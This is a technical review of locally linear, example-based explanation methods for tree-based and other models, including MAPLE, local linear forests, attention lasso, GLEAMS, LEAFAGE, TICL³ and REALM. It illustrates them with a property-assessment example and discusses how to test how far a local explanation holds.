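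This can go wrong in two ways. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) argues that when other features are available, the trees will probably not split on the interacting pair at all. The weights then mix suburban and central houses, and neither the examples nor the slopes reflect the interaction. Alternatively, the trees find the interaction below the root. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) tests trees on the function

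$$Y = X_1X_2 + \alpha X_1$$

with $\alpha$ set to 0 and to 0.02. If both features are equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$, a value of 0.02 lets a root split on $X_1$ remove about 0.04 per cent of the variance. That is tiny, but once a tree has made this split, a split on $X_2$ removes all the variance that remains. At the root, $X_2$ is still worth nothing. A forest with enough data could therefore have good weights and accurate predictions while MAPLE gives $X_2$ no slope. Summing over all splits would fix the second problem but not the first. Effects rarely cancel exactly in real data, but a partial cancellation may be enough to push a feature out of the top $d$.

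### What each output explains

The weights are the example-based explanation. For the owner of house 2, MAPLE would list the sales with the largest weights. The entries of $\hat\beta_x$ are the local explanation, for instance the number of dollars per square foot. The ranking and the choice of $d$ features are global because they apply to all inputs, but they give much less than a full global explanation, since they only identify which features get slopes and don't include any threshold or direction of effect.

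MAPLE produces no global rules, but it can help detect a global pattern, because a jump in the output also shows up in the weights. In the six-point example, the inputs 0.48 and 0.52 have no neighbours in common. Someone still has to compare their neighbours and describe the jump in words or as a rule.

The weights measure resemblance rather than influence. If the weights stay fixed, the local regression's prediction is a sum over the outcomes,

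$$\hat f_{\text{MAPLE}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad \ell(x) = z^{\top}(Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}W,$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the $z_i$ and $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. Verdinelli and Wasserman use an expression of this kind for their own forest-based lines. At 0.48 in the two-tree example, the first three points have weights of 0.17, 0.42 and 0.42, but their values of $\ell_i$ are $-0.21$, 0.30 and 0.92. Raising the outcome at 0.1 would lower the prediction at 0.48, because it would tilt the line downwards. An owner who wants to know which sales drove a valuation should see $\ell_i$, and an owner who wants comparable houses should see $w_i$.

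The slopes are exact over a limited area. As long as a change to the input crosses no split in any tree, the weights stay the same, so MAPLE's prediction follows the same line. In the example, this holds anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. A forest of 100 deep trees can have thousands of splits, so the area around an input may be very small. Outside that area, the line only approximates MAPLE's own predictions.

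### Fitting to outcomes or to another model

So far the outcomes $y_i$ have been observed values, such as sale prices. Fitted to these outcomes, MAPLE is itself the predictive model, and its explanations describe its own calculations. An assessor's office could replace its boosted trees with MAPLE and publish the local slopes and past sales used to calculate each assessed value.

An office that wants to keep its existing model $g$ can fit MAPLE to that model's predictions, replacing each $y_i$ with $g(x_i)$. The forest, feature scores and regressions then describe $g$, and MAPLE becomes a surrogate for it. This requires only a set of inputs and the ability to run $g$ on them. The SHAP library includes a MAPLE wrapper that takes a background dataset and a function that returns the model's outputs. The wrapper can also multiply each slope by the difference between the feature's value and its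 average, which makes the results roughly comparable to SHAP values.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) group MAPLE with LIME as a local surrogate and distinguish it by its supervised neighbourhood. This description is fair when MAPLE is fitted to another model. Some of LIME's altered inputs may describe houses that could not exist. MAPLE avoids this problem by fitting its lines to real inputs, but it has little data to use where real houses are scarce. Plumb and colleagues found MAPLE more faithful than LIME on most of their datasets.

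When MAPLE is a surrogate for $g$, a high weight shows that MAPLE's forest, fitted to $g$'s predictions, puts two houses in the same leaves. It does not show that the sale influenced $g$ during training, and the sale may not have been in $g$'s training data.

Plumb and colleagues also built MAPLE on boosted trees, again computing the weights from shared leaves. These weights are harder to interpret, because two houses that share a leaf in the fiftieth tree have similar errors left over from the first forty-nine, but not necessarily similar prices. The weighted average of the outcomes also no longer equals the ensemble's prediction. The feature scores give more weight to the first few trees, because later trees have less variance left to remove.

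### How accurately MAPLE predicts

Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with linear regression, random forests, boosted trees and SILO on eight datasets from the public UCI repository, each with 392 to 2,214 rows, and averaged the errors over 50 trials. MAPLE was at least as accurate as the tree ensembles on every dataset except Music, and much more accurate on some. Music has 1,059 rows and 69 features. A linear model has more coefficients to estimate than an average does, so it can be less accurate if the outcome has little local slope, which may be what happened on Music.

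MAPLE gained most over forests on the Crimes, Day and Happiness datasets. On all three, a plain linear regression did about as well as MAPLE. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), a later paper with Plumb as lead author, notes that the relationship in Day is very close to linear. A forest can only approximate a straight line with steps, so almost any method that fits lines will beat it on such data. The large gains are therefore better evidence of the weakness of forests than of the value of supervised neighbourhoods. Linear regression is the better choice for data like these, because its slopes are the same for every input and a local explanation would add nothing.

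The evidence for SILO has a similar weakness. Verdinelli and Wasserman report that SILO's local linear models often predict better than the forest alone, but according to Künzel and colleagues, the forests in the original comparison were untuned. The MAPLE results do support the more modest claim that replacing a forest with MAPLE to get explanations usually doesn't reduce accuracy, which is enough to justify using the method.

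### Cost, scale and missing guarantees

A forest averages numbers already stored in its leaves. MAPLE has to find the weights and solve a new regression for every input, which a NIPS reviewer of the paper by Plumb and colleagues called inefficient. Choosing $d$ multiplies the work. With 102 features and 500 validation rows, trying every possible $d$ takes 51,000 regressions.

MAPLE fits a regression for each input, as LIME does. The extra computation hardly matters for a single explanation. It matters more if MAPLE is the predictive model, because then every prediction needs a regression, even when nobody asks for an explanation. An assessor with 1.9 million parcels would have to solve 1.9 million regressions.

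MAPLE is slower on large training sets. With half a million training rows and 100 trees, comparing leaves one by one takes 50 million comparisons per input, though an index of the points in each leaf would avoid most of them. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* used MAPLE on its smaller regression datasets but called it slow on a set of 515,345 songs, and evaluated the explanations there with LIME alone. The slowness is partly due to implementation. Bloniarz and colleagues had used the same songs in their work on SILO, which they designed to run on many machines at once, with each machine learning its own part of the weighting function without needing to communicate with the others during training.

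The same reviewer objected that the largest dataset had only 2,214 rows, and so kept the recommendation at a marginal accept. Besides speed, the reviewer worried that a complex model trained on a lot of data may have a much more intricate response than anything in the eight UCI datasets. The experiments could not show whether a forest would fit such a response.

The reviewer also asked how much of MAPLE's success as an explainer came from DStump and how much from SILO. The paper compares MAPLE with SILO alone on predictive accuracy, where selecting features helped in some cases, but it compares MAPLE's explanations only with LIME's. Plumb and colleagues replied that SILO gives every feature a slope, so its explanations would be more complex than MAPLE's. That is true, but it does not answer the question. Comparing MAPLE's explanations with SILO's would have measured how much faithfulness,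 if any, MAPLE loses by making them shorter.

Plumb and colleagues count a model as interpretable if a person can carry out its calculations. MAPLE's last step easily meets this standard, since it only requires multiplying $d$ numbers by $d$ slopes and adding the results. Another reviewer asked whether the standard was too narrow, because understanding something also involves being able to predict what it will do. The six-point example supports the reviewer's point, since anyone can calculate the prediction at 0.48 from a flat line but would get the wrong answer by using the same line at 0.52.

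MAPLE also came without theoretical guarantees, although SILO has one. Bloniarz and colleagues proved that SILO is consistent, meaning its predictions approach the true average outcome as the data grow, but this does not guarantee correct slopes. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) summarises the conditions: the true function is continuous, the leaves shrink, and one sample determines the splits while another supplies the points for the regression. MAPLE normally uses the same training points for both, and it drops features. A jump in the true function also breaks the continuity condition, so the proof does not cover the cases in which local explanations are most likely to mislead.

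Later work has filled some of these gaps for methods close to MAPLE. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* introduces the attention lasso, which fits a sparse regression at each input and blends it with a global one. The paper proves that, in a simplified version, the local regressions recover the right features and signs even when the same data determine the neighbourhoods and the slopes. The proof assumes that the true function is continuous and piecewise linear.

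Verdinelli and Wasserman give confidence intervals for the predictions of forest-guided lines. They grow an ordinary forest on half the data, replace its weights with a smooth kernel of similar shape, and fit the lines to the other half. They refit at several neighbourhood widths to estimate the bias caused by curvature in the true function, then subtract it. In two simulations with 500 points and five features, their 90 per cent intervals covered the truth between 84 and 94 per cent of the time at the inputs they tested. For slopes, they suggest less formal intervals at a range of widths. An office that used MAPLE could do something similar with little extra code. If a slope changed sharply as the neighbourhood widened, the office would have a reason not to send it to a homeowner.

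## Other models that give more than one kind of explanation

MAPLE uses the same weights for its examples and its slopes, but its only global output is a choice of features, and its slopes can vary widely when few training points have much weight. Several other methods address one or both of these problems. Some keep the forest weights and change the regression. Others first divide the input space into regions, or find the nearest place where the model being explained changes its decision.

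### Local linear forests: steadier lines

*Local Linear Forests* (Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) adds a ridge penalty, $\lambda\lVert b\rVert_2^2$, to the sum that SILO's weighted regression minimises. The penalty discourages large slopes $b$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives SILO's line, while a very large $\lambda$ flattens the line and leaves the ordinary forest prediction. Cross-validation picks a value in between by testing each candidate on held-out data.

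The penalty makes predictions more stable when neighbours are few and prices are noisy, but it also distorts the slopes. For example, suppose three equally weighted sales have living areas of 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 square feet, and their prices rise by $100 per square foot. The variance of the living areas is about 6,667, and a $\lambda$ of that size halves the slope to $50. An owner who read this slope as the price of an extra square foot would underestimate it by half.

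The second change concerns the trees. Before each split, the algorithm fits a ridge regression to the training points in that part of the tree, then chooses the split that best separates the errors left over. Friedberg and colleagues tried this on a standard test function,

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\text{noise}.$$

Ordinary trees split most often on $x_4$, which has the strongest linear effect. The new trees rarely split on $x_4$ or $x_5$ because the final regression can fit linear effects. This leaves more splits for the nonlinear terms.

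This makes the weights less useful as examples. If price rose by $100 per square foot everywhere, separating a 1,000-square-foot house from a 2,000-square-foot one would do little to improve such a forest's fit, because both follow the same pricing rule. But an owner wouldn't accept the two houses as comparable sales.

The gains in accuracy can be large. With 1,000 training points, 50 features and moderate noise, the local linear forest had a typical error of 2.12 on the test function, against 3.00 for a random forest and 3.17 for boosted trees. With ten features and much more noise, the random forest was slightly better. Friedberg and colleagues contrast their results with the roughly 5 per cent reduction in squared error that Bloniarz and colleagues reported for SILO on the same function. They attribute the difference to the penalty and the new splits, though they did not run SILO.

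Local linear forests also come with confidence intervals for their predictions, which assume that the true function is smooth. On the test function, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 59 to 75 per cent of the time. On a sum of two S-curves, chosen to favour ordinary forests, they contained it about 90 per cent of the time. The paper gives no intervals for the slopes, and leaves estimating the slopes for their own sake to future work. A local linear forest is therefore a good choice for predicting a smooth outcome, but MAPLE or SILO is safer if the examples matter.

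### The attention lasso: how far does one equation go?

The attention lasso, from *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, does include a global model. It fits one lasso to all the training data and grows a random forest. For an input $x$, it then calculates $s_i(x)$, the share of trees in which training point $i$ falls in the same leaf, and converts these shares into weights:

$$w_i(x)=\frac{\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)} .$$

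A second lasso uses these weights and the same penalty as the first. The final prediction blends the two:

$$\hat y(x)=(1-m)\,\hat y_{\text{global}}(x)+m\,\hat y_{\text{local}}(x).$$

Both models are linear, so their slopes blend in the same way. If the global slope is $80 per square foot, the local slope is $120 and $m$ is 0.25, the owner gets a slope of $90. Cross-validation sets $m$, which takes little extra time because the same stored predictions work for every candidate value.

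The blending weight $m$ roughly measures how far global structure suffices. At $m=0$, the global equation predicts best on its own, while at $m=1$ it adds nothing to the local models. But a low $m$ can also mean that the neighbourhoods hold too few points to support a good local model. And because $m$ reflects an average over all houses, a jump that affects only 2 per cent of them will barely change it. The paper offers a version that chooses a separate $m$ for each input, using the validation errors of similar training points, which should help with small groups.

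The meaning of $m$ also depends on the temperature $\tau$. The shares $s_i$ lie between 0 and 1, so at the default $\tau=1$ a training point that shares every leaf with the input gets only 2.7 times the weight of one that shares none. If 50 training points out of 1,000 share every leaf and the rest share none, the 50 together get about an eighth of the weight, so a model fitted with these weights is hardly local. Weights this flat seem unlikely to produce the larger gains in the paper's experiments, so the software may sharpen them in a way the formula doesn't show.

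In practice $m$ can be unstable. One experiment used 45 mass-spectrometry images of prostate tissue to distinguish tumour from normal pixels, with ten random divisions into training and test images. Cross-validation set $m$ to 1 in three divisions, to 0 in three, and to 0.2 or 0.3 in the other four. In one division with $m=0.2$, the global lasso gave every pixel the same prediction, so only the local models distinguished tumour from normal pixels, despite their low weight. On a series of US economic data, a model trained on the first 60 per cent had $m=0.8$ but predicted the remainder 15 per cent worse than the plain lasso.

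The method did well on more ordinary tabular data. It had a lower squared error than the lasso on 11 of 12 UCI datasets and was the best of seven methods on four. It beat local linear forests on seven and lost to them on five.

| Dataset | Attention lasso | Local linear forest | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 75.0% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| Automobile | 37.1% | 9.2% | 32.6% | 27.4% |
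| Communities and crime | 3.1% | −1.7% | 1.2% | −1.5% |
| Real-estate valuation | 18.2% | 22.6% | 29.5% | 24.2% |

The figures are reductions in squared error relative to the lasso. On the crime data, a single equation does almost as well as anything else, as it did in MAPLE's experiments. On the property data, both methods that fit local lines were less accurate than a plain forest, so an assessor should not assume that local lines will improve accuracy.

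For a global explanation, the paper clusters the local slopes or plots how they vary. Among 228 patients with advanced prostate cancer, the slope for brain metastasis varied widely between patients, while the slope for the gene PTEN was nearly constant. A doctor could treat the PTEN slope as a general rule, but not the slope for brain metastasis. For all five cancer types tested, the patient-level models also ranked survival times slightly better than a separate model for each type.

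The theory shows that a global line can miss local slopes. If the outcome is $|x-\tfrac12|$ and $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the falling and rising halves cancel, and a suitably penalised global lasso gives $x$ a slope of zero. The simplified local version finds the slope of $-1$ below $\tfrac12$ and $+1$ above it. However, the proof assumes there are no interactions or jumps, and it covers a single tree instead of a forest. The attention lasso suits data with many features and suspected subgroups, where the global equation stabilises noisy local models, but it detects jumps poorly.

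### GLEAMS: a map of linear cells

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds a single surrogate model that gives both local and global explanations. It needs no training data, only the range of each feature and the ability to run the explained model. It spreads sample points evenly over the box defined by these ranges, runs the model at each point and fits one linear regression. If the regression accounts for less than 95 per cent of the variation, GLEAMS splits the box in two along one feature and repeats the process in each part, until the fit is good enough or too few points remain.

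To choose the cut, it sorts the points by each feature in turn and keeps a running total of the regression's errors, multiplied by the feature values:

$$B_j(t)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt n}\sum_{i\le nt}(y_i-\hat y_i)\,\tilde x_i ,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ contains the features and a constant 1, $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. If one line fits everywhere, positive and negative errors offset each other and the total stays near zero. Where the level or the slope changes, the total drifts away from zero, and GLEAMS cuts at the largest peak.

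This works well on the predicted price that steps up by $50,000 at a lot size of 10,000 square feet. For points spread evenly from 9,000 to 11,000 square feet, the total peaks at the step. Cutting there produces two cells with flat lines $50,000 apart. The owner of a 9,900-square-foot lot would still get a slope of zero, but could also see that the cell ends 100 square feet away and see the predicted price on the other side.

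The global ranking of features is less reliable. GLEAMS averages the absolute slopes over all cells, weighted by volume:

$$I_j=\sum_R \frac{V(R)}{V(\mathcal X)}\,\bigl|\hat\beta_j^R\bigr| ,$$

where $V(R)$ is the volume of cell $R$ and $V(\mathcal X)$ that of the whole box. In the example, lot size has a slope of zero in both cells, so its importance is zero although it moves the price by $50,000. Anyone who read only the ranking would miss the jump that the cells had revealed. Weighting by volume also gives influence to combinations of features that no real house has, such as a mansion on a tiny lot.

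Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with LIME and SHAP by checking whether varying features with larger scores changed the prediction more. The result is 1 when the two rank orders match perfectly.

| Data | Explained model | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Wine | Neural network | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| House sales | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
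| House sales | Neural network | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease | Boosted trees | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's disease | Neural network | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The test varied each feature only within GLEAMS's own cells, which ought to have favoured GLEAMS, so the failures on neural networks are serious. Visani and colleagues attribute them to the larger number of features in the house and Parkinson's data, and expect more sample points to help. More points can only help to a limited extent, because cutting each of 20 features once produces over a million cells. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, which rules out neighbourhood codes. It is most useful when someone has to explain a model with a few numerical inputs many times, because reading a slope from the finished map requires no further runs of the model.

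### LEAFAGE: examples chosen by the slopes

LEAFAGE (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2019) explains models that choose between two classes, such as a lender's "good loan" and "bad loan". It fits the slopes first and then uses them to choose the examples, whereas MAPLE uses its examples to fit the slopes.

For an application $z$ that the model rejected, LEAFAGE finds the most similar training case that the model accepted. This case should lie near the boundary between acceptance and rejection. LEAFAGE then takes the nearest training cases from each class around it, ten per feature in the experiments, and fits a linear classifier with slopes $w$. Finally, it ranks every training case $t$ by

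$$b(t)=\lvert w^{\top}t-w^{\top}z\rvert\cdot\lVert t-z\rVert ,$$

and shows the five closest from each class. The first factor measures how differently the local line scores the two cases, and the second is the ordinary distance between them.

Because the factors are multiplied, any case with exactly the same linear score as $z$ has a dissimilarity of zero, however far it is from $z$. A small loan to an applicant with poor credit and a large loan to one with excellent credit could therefore count as identical. The examples will also be wrong if the slopes are wrong.

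LEAFAGE always describes the nearest boundary, even if $z$ is some distance from it. This helps a rejected applicant, because the slopes concern the change from rejection to acceptance, and the accepted cases are examples of successful applications. But the slopes do not describe small changes around $z$, where the decision may not change.

Adhikari and colleagues tested how well the local line reproduced the explained model's ranking of nearby cases. For models with linear boundaries, LIME was significantly better in 11 of 18 tests. For decision trees, random forests and nearest neighbours, LEAFAGE was better in five of 18. On an artificial dataset designed to be difficult, LEAFAGE scored 67.4 for a random forest and LIME scored 61.4, but chance gives 50 on this scale. Their claim that LEAFAGE is better overall on non-linear models is fair only if it means slightly better.

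Its user study is more informative for anyone deciding what to show a homeowner. The study used the same Ames house sales as the assessor's tutorial, and 86 people passed its attention checks. They had to predict whether the system would give a similar house a high or low value.

| Explanation | Score on the prediction task | "I understand how the system made the prediction" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
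| None | 8.40 | 3.66 |
| Feature importance | 7.20 | 3.92 |
| Examples | 8.83 | 4.07 |
| Both | 8.56 | 4.13 |

People who saw feature importance alone felt better informed than people who saw no explanation, but their predictions were significantly worse. The charts showed the size of each feature's contribution but not its direction, which may explain some of the confusion. Adding feature importance to examples made no significant difference to how informed people felt or how well they predicted. LEAFAGE is therefore a reasonable choice for yes-or-no decisions, with the examples shown first and the importance chart optional.

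### Two successors from 2026

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) replace the forest with a tabular foundation model. Their method, TICL³, first has the foundation model predict each training row's label without access to that label, and fits one shared linear model to these predictions. For a new input, it retrieves the training rows whose representations in the foundation model are most similar to the input's, and fits a second linear model to the shared model's errors on those rows. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models' outputs. If TICL³ valued houses, an owner could learn that living area adds $80 per square foot in general and another $25 among similar houses.

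Of all the methods here, TICL³ comes closest to giving all three kinds of explanation at once. It is also accurate. Over 386 benchmark evaluations in classification, it trailed its foundation model by 1.1 percentage points on average and beat CatBoost in 266. It was better than MAPLE at identifying the relevant features, by 4.7 points on a score that penalises both missed features and wrongly selected ones. However, its slopes do not explain why the foundation model treats two rows as similar. A reader can follow MAPLE's splits to see why it chose a neighbour, but cannot do the same with a neural network's internal numbers.

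Eisenberg and colleagues also bound the distance between the linear output $\hat\eta$ and the foundation model's own output $\eta$:

$$\lVert\eta-\hat\eta\rVert_2\le(L\Delta+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac{\lVert z-\bar z\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the radius of the neighbourhood in the foundation model's representation, and $L$ is how fast the shared model's errors can change across that neighbourhood. $\epsilon$ allows for the different training rows behind each prediction, $\lVert z-\bar z\rVert_2$ is the input's distance from the centre of its neighbours, and $\alpha(1-\rho)$ is the strength of a ridge penalty. Nobody knows $L$ or $\epsilon$ in practice, and a jump within the neighbourhood can make $L$ very large. But $\Delta$ and the distance from the centre are easy to calculate, so a user could distrust the slopes when either is unusually large. Even a tight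 bound would apply only to the prediction, not to whether the slopes are correct.

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) also uses a map, but takes its regions from a neural network. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input. A deep network can have so many of these linear regions that nearly every input has its own. REALM therefore trains a simpler network to imitate the original, groups inputs with similar on-off patterns into a chosen number of regions, and fits a linear model in each. A separate linear classifier, called the explanatory gate, shows which features put an input in one region or another.

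REALM was the most accurate of the interpretable models on all three tabular datasets tested, though XGBoost and an ordinary neural network were more accurate. On California house prices it used 150 regions, each with its own equation, which is too many to give a simple account of the housing market. The gate also predicted the regions less accurately on this dataset than on the others.

More regions also make each explanation less stable. Cheng and colleagues analyse an idealised model with known regions and random disturbances to the input. Their guarantee that an input stays in its region applies only if that region's margin over the next-best one exceeds an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2\log(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of regions. Going from five regions to 150 nearly doubles the required margin. Each region also has fewer training points, so small effects are harder to detect. REALM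 makes most sense for someone who already has a neural network and can approximate it with a few regions.

### Which methods warn of a misleading slope?

| Method | Examples | Local slopes | Global account | Predicts or explains | Warning of its own failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Yes | Yes, for selected features | Feature selection | Either | None built in, but neighbours may reveal a jump |
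| Local linear forest | Weights, less suited to this use | Yes, shrunk | No | Predicts | Intervals for predictions only |
| Attention lasso | Yes, from the weights | Yes, blended | One equation and clusters of slopes | Predicts | Indirect, from the blending weight |
| GLEAMS | No | Yes, per cell | Map of cells and a ranking | Explains | Cell edges and quality of fit |
| LEAFAGE | Yes, from both classes | Yes, at the nearest boundary | No | Explains | None |
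| TICL³ | Yes, retrieved rows | Yes, shared plus correction | One shared equation | Predicts | None built in, but parts of the error bound are measurable |
| REALM | No | Yes, per region | Regions and a gate | Predicts | Small margin between regions |

The last column matters most for the owner of the 9,900-square-foot lot. A flat slope is correct there, and the four methods that fit a new line to weighted neighbours of each input (MAPLE, local linear forests, the attention lasso and TICL³) could all give that slope without showing the jump. An interval around the predicted price would not help, because the prediction is right. A high blending weight would not help either, since local lines can fit well on both sides of the jump. Only GLEAMS and REALM store an edge that someone can compare with the lot's position, though that edge can be in the wrong place.

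An assessor's office could use this without replacing its model. It could take the examples and slopes from MAPLE, fit GLEAMS once to the same model, and withhold the slope for any house close to a cell edge where the price jumps. GLEAMS cannot handle neighbourhood codes, so the office would need a separate map for each neighbourhood, with the code held fixed.

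## Measuring how far from its input a local explanation holds

Before an assessor's office sends homeowners a price per square foot, it needs to know how much each house's features can change before the figure no longer holds. It can find out by applying the explanation to other inputs and comparing the results with the model's predictions. Measuring the distance to the nearest jump in the predictions isn't enough, because a slope can also become less accurate gradually where the model's response curves.

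### Why a perfect score at one input means little

Plumb and colleagues observe that most evaluations compare an explanation with the model only at the input it explains. A useless explanation can pass this test. If a model predicts $2x$, its prediction at $x=3$ is 6, so the explanation "always 6" is exactly right there, although it gives the feature no effect. If we then draw new inputs $x'$ around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant explanation has an error of $2(x'-3)$ at each one, and its root-mean-square error is $2\times0.1=0.2$. The correct explanation, $2x'$, still has no error.

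Plumb and colleagues therefore score explanations with what they call the causal local explanation metric:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;x'\sim p_x}\bigl[\text{loss}\bigl(e_x(x'),\,f(x')\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the explained model, $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $p_x$ is a distribution centred on $x$. The tester makes an explanation for one input, changes the input slightly, and checks whether the explanation still predicts the model's output.

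The word "causal" refers to the model's response. Anyone who can run the model can do a controlled experiment on it by changing one feature, holding the others fixed and seeing how the output changes. The result may not hold in the housing market. If the model adds $8,000 for a second bathroom, an owner who installs one may gain less, because houses with two bathrooms may also tend to have better kitchens, and the data do not record kitchen quality.

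The score depends heavily on how widely the new inputs are spread. In the earlier example of the 9,900-square-foot lot, the predicted price steps up by $50,000 at 10,000 square feet, and the explanation gives lot size no effect. If the new lot sizes have a standard deviation of 20 square feet, almost none reach the step, and the root-mean-square error is about $27. The error rises to about $7,500 with a standard deviation of 50 square feet, and to about $19,900 with 100.

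The number of draws matters too. Plumb and colleagues drew five new inputs for each test input. With a standard deviation of 50 square feet, each draw has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the step, so there is an 89 per cent chance that none of the five does. Five draws are enough for an average over hundreds of houses, but an office checking one owner's slope would need many more.

### MAPLE against LIME

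Plumb and colleagues rescaled every feature and outcome to a standard deviation of 1, drew the new inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averaged the errors over 25 trials. They used LIME and MAPLE to explain first MAPLE's own predictions and then those of a support vector regression (SVR), whose response is smooth with its standard settings.

| Dataset | Features | LIME explaining MAPLE | MAPLE explaining itself | LIME explaining SVR | MAPLE explaining SVR |
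|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 7 | 0.178 | 0.042 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Communities | 102 | 0.409 | 0.130 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 102 | 0.276 | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.232 |
| Day | 14 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Happiness | 7 | 0.050 | 0.00003 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 11 | 0.238 | 0.070 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Music | 69 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Winequality-red | 11 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.295 | 0.204 |

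MAPLE had a large advantage in explaining itself, since its local line is exact until a change to the input crosses a split in one of its trees. Explaining the SVR was a fairer test, and there MAPLE had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets, though only narrowly on Communities and Music. LIME's lead on the eighth, Crimes, was not statistically significant. The SVR's output is smooth, so this comparison did not test either method near a jump.

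The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the constant explanation that motivated the metric. For a linear model, the constant's score is 0.1 times the length of the vector of slopes. If the features are uncorrelated and the predictions vary no more than the outcomes, that length is at most 1, so the constant scores 0.1 or less. Every SVR score in the table is worse than 0.1. This estimate is rough, because correlated features or steep curves could raise the constant's score, but the constant might have scored better than both methods.

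This could happen because the metric combines errors in the surrogate's slopes with error in its value at the input. A surrogate with accurate slopes can still be slightly too high or too low at the input, where the constant matches the model exactly. Comparing the predicted change, $e_x(x')-e_x(x)$, with the model's actual change, $f(x')-f(x)$, would test only the slopes.

### Who chooses the width?

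The ranking changed when Plumb and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the new inputs to 0.25. MAPLE was still significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red. LIME was significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features.

Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably wide for a local explanation in high dimensions. For a single feature, about 95 per cent of the draws fall within an interval one unit wide, roughly a sixth of a typical feature's range. With 102 features, the chance that a draw falls within the interval for every feature is about half a per cent.

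However, having many features also widens the neighbourhood tested at 0.1. A typical draw lies about $\sigma\sqrt{p}$ from the input, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $p$ the number of features. That distance is 1.01 for Crimes at $\sigma = 0.1$, and 0.94 for Day even at $\sigma = 0.25$. If 0.25 is acceptable for Day, a large neighbourhood alone is a weak reason to reject the LIME results. If distance is what matters, 0.1 may already be too wide for Crimes.

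The reversal may have more to do with how each method defines its neighbourhood. In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues weight an artificial input $z$ by $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ now stands for LIME's own width setting. MAPLE's neighbourhood depends on where the forest splits. A test at a given width favours whichever method fitted its line over a similar range. The test also changes each feature independently, as LIME does, so with 102 correlated features it produces many combinations unlike anything in the data MAPLE learned from.

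The right width depends on what the user wants to know. An owner planning a 400-square-foot extension needs a slope that holds over 400 square feet, while someone checking whether a 20-square-foot measuring error matters needs one that holds over only 20. The scores at 0.1 and 0.25 are useful for different questions, and a curve of error against width would serve both users.

In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) recommend showing users explanations fitted in neighbourhoods of different widths. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and explained one prediction with linear classifiers fitted within circles of different radii. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones. To separate real changes from sampling noise, they then fitted 500 classifiers at each radius,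 each to a fresh sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, the classifiers' accuracy tended to fall, and the coefficient again changed from negative to positive.

Both signs of a coefficient can be correct, each over its own range. Choosing a width means trading accuracy against coverage, the size of the area an explanation describes. Auditing theory calls similar quantities local loss and local mass. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave the final choice of width to the user. That works when the user wants to understand the model, but a lender with something to hide could choose a width at which a sensitive feature's coefficient is near zero. An auditor should therefore ask for explanations across the whole range of widths.

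### Finding the width from a permitted error

The alternative to choosing a width is to choose an acceptable error and calculate how far the explanation can go before exceeding it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box centred on an input $x_0$ within which the explanation stays accurate enough:

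$$\max\ w \quad\text{such that}\quad 1-|f(x)-e_{x_0}(x)|\ \ge\ \theta \quad\text{for every } x \text{ within } w \text{ of } x_0 \text{ on each feature.}$$

For predictions between 0 and 1, a threshold of $\theta=0.75$ permits an error of up to 0.25.

The Ecertify algorithm tests a box by running the model at sampled points inside it. If all the points pass, it tries a larger box. If one fails, it tries a size between the failed box and the last one that passed. For the 9,900-square-foot lot and a permitted error of $5,000, a half-width of 50 square feet would pass and 200 would fail, and the search would close in on 100. The owner would then learn that the flat slope holds for changes of up to about 100 square feet.

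Sampling can miss a small area where the explanation fails. If the area fills a share $v$ of the box, $Q$ random queries all miss it with probability $(1-v)^Q$. If it fills 1 per cent of the box, 100 queries all miss it about 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 queries almost never do. The risk grows with the number of features. If the explanation fails only when five features are all in the top tenth of their ranges, the area fills one part in 100,000 of the box, and 1,000 queries all miss it 99 per cent of the time.

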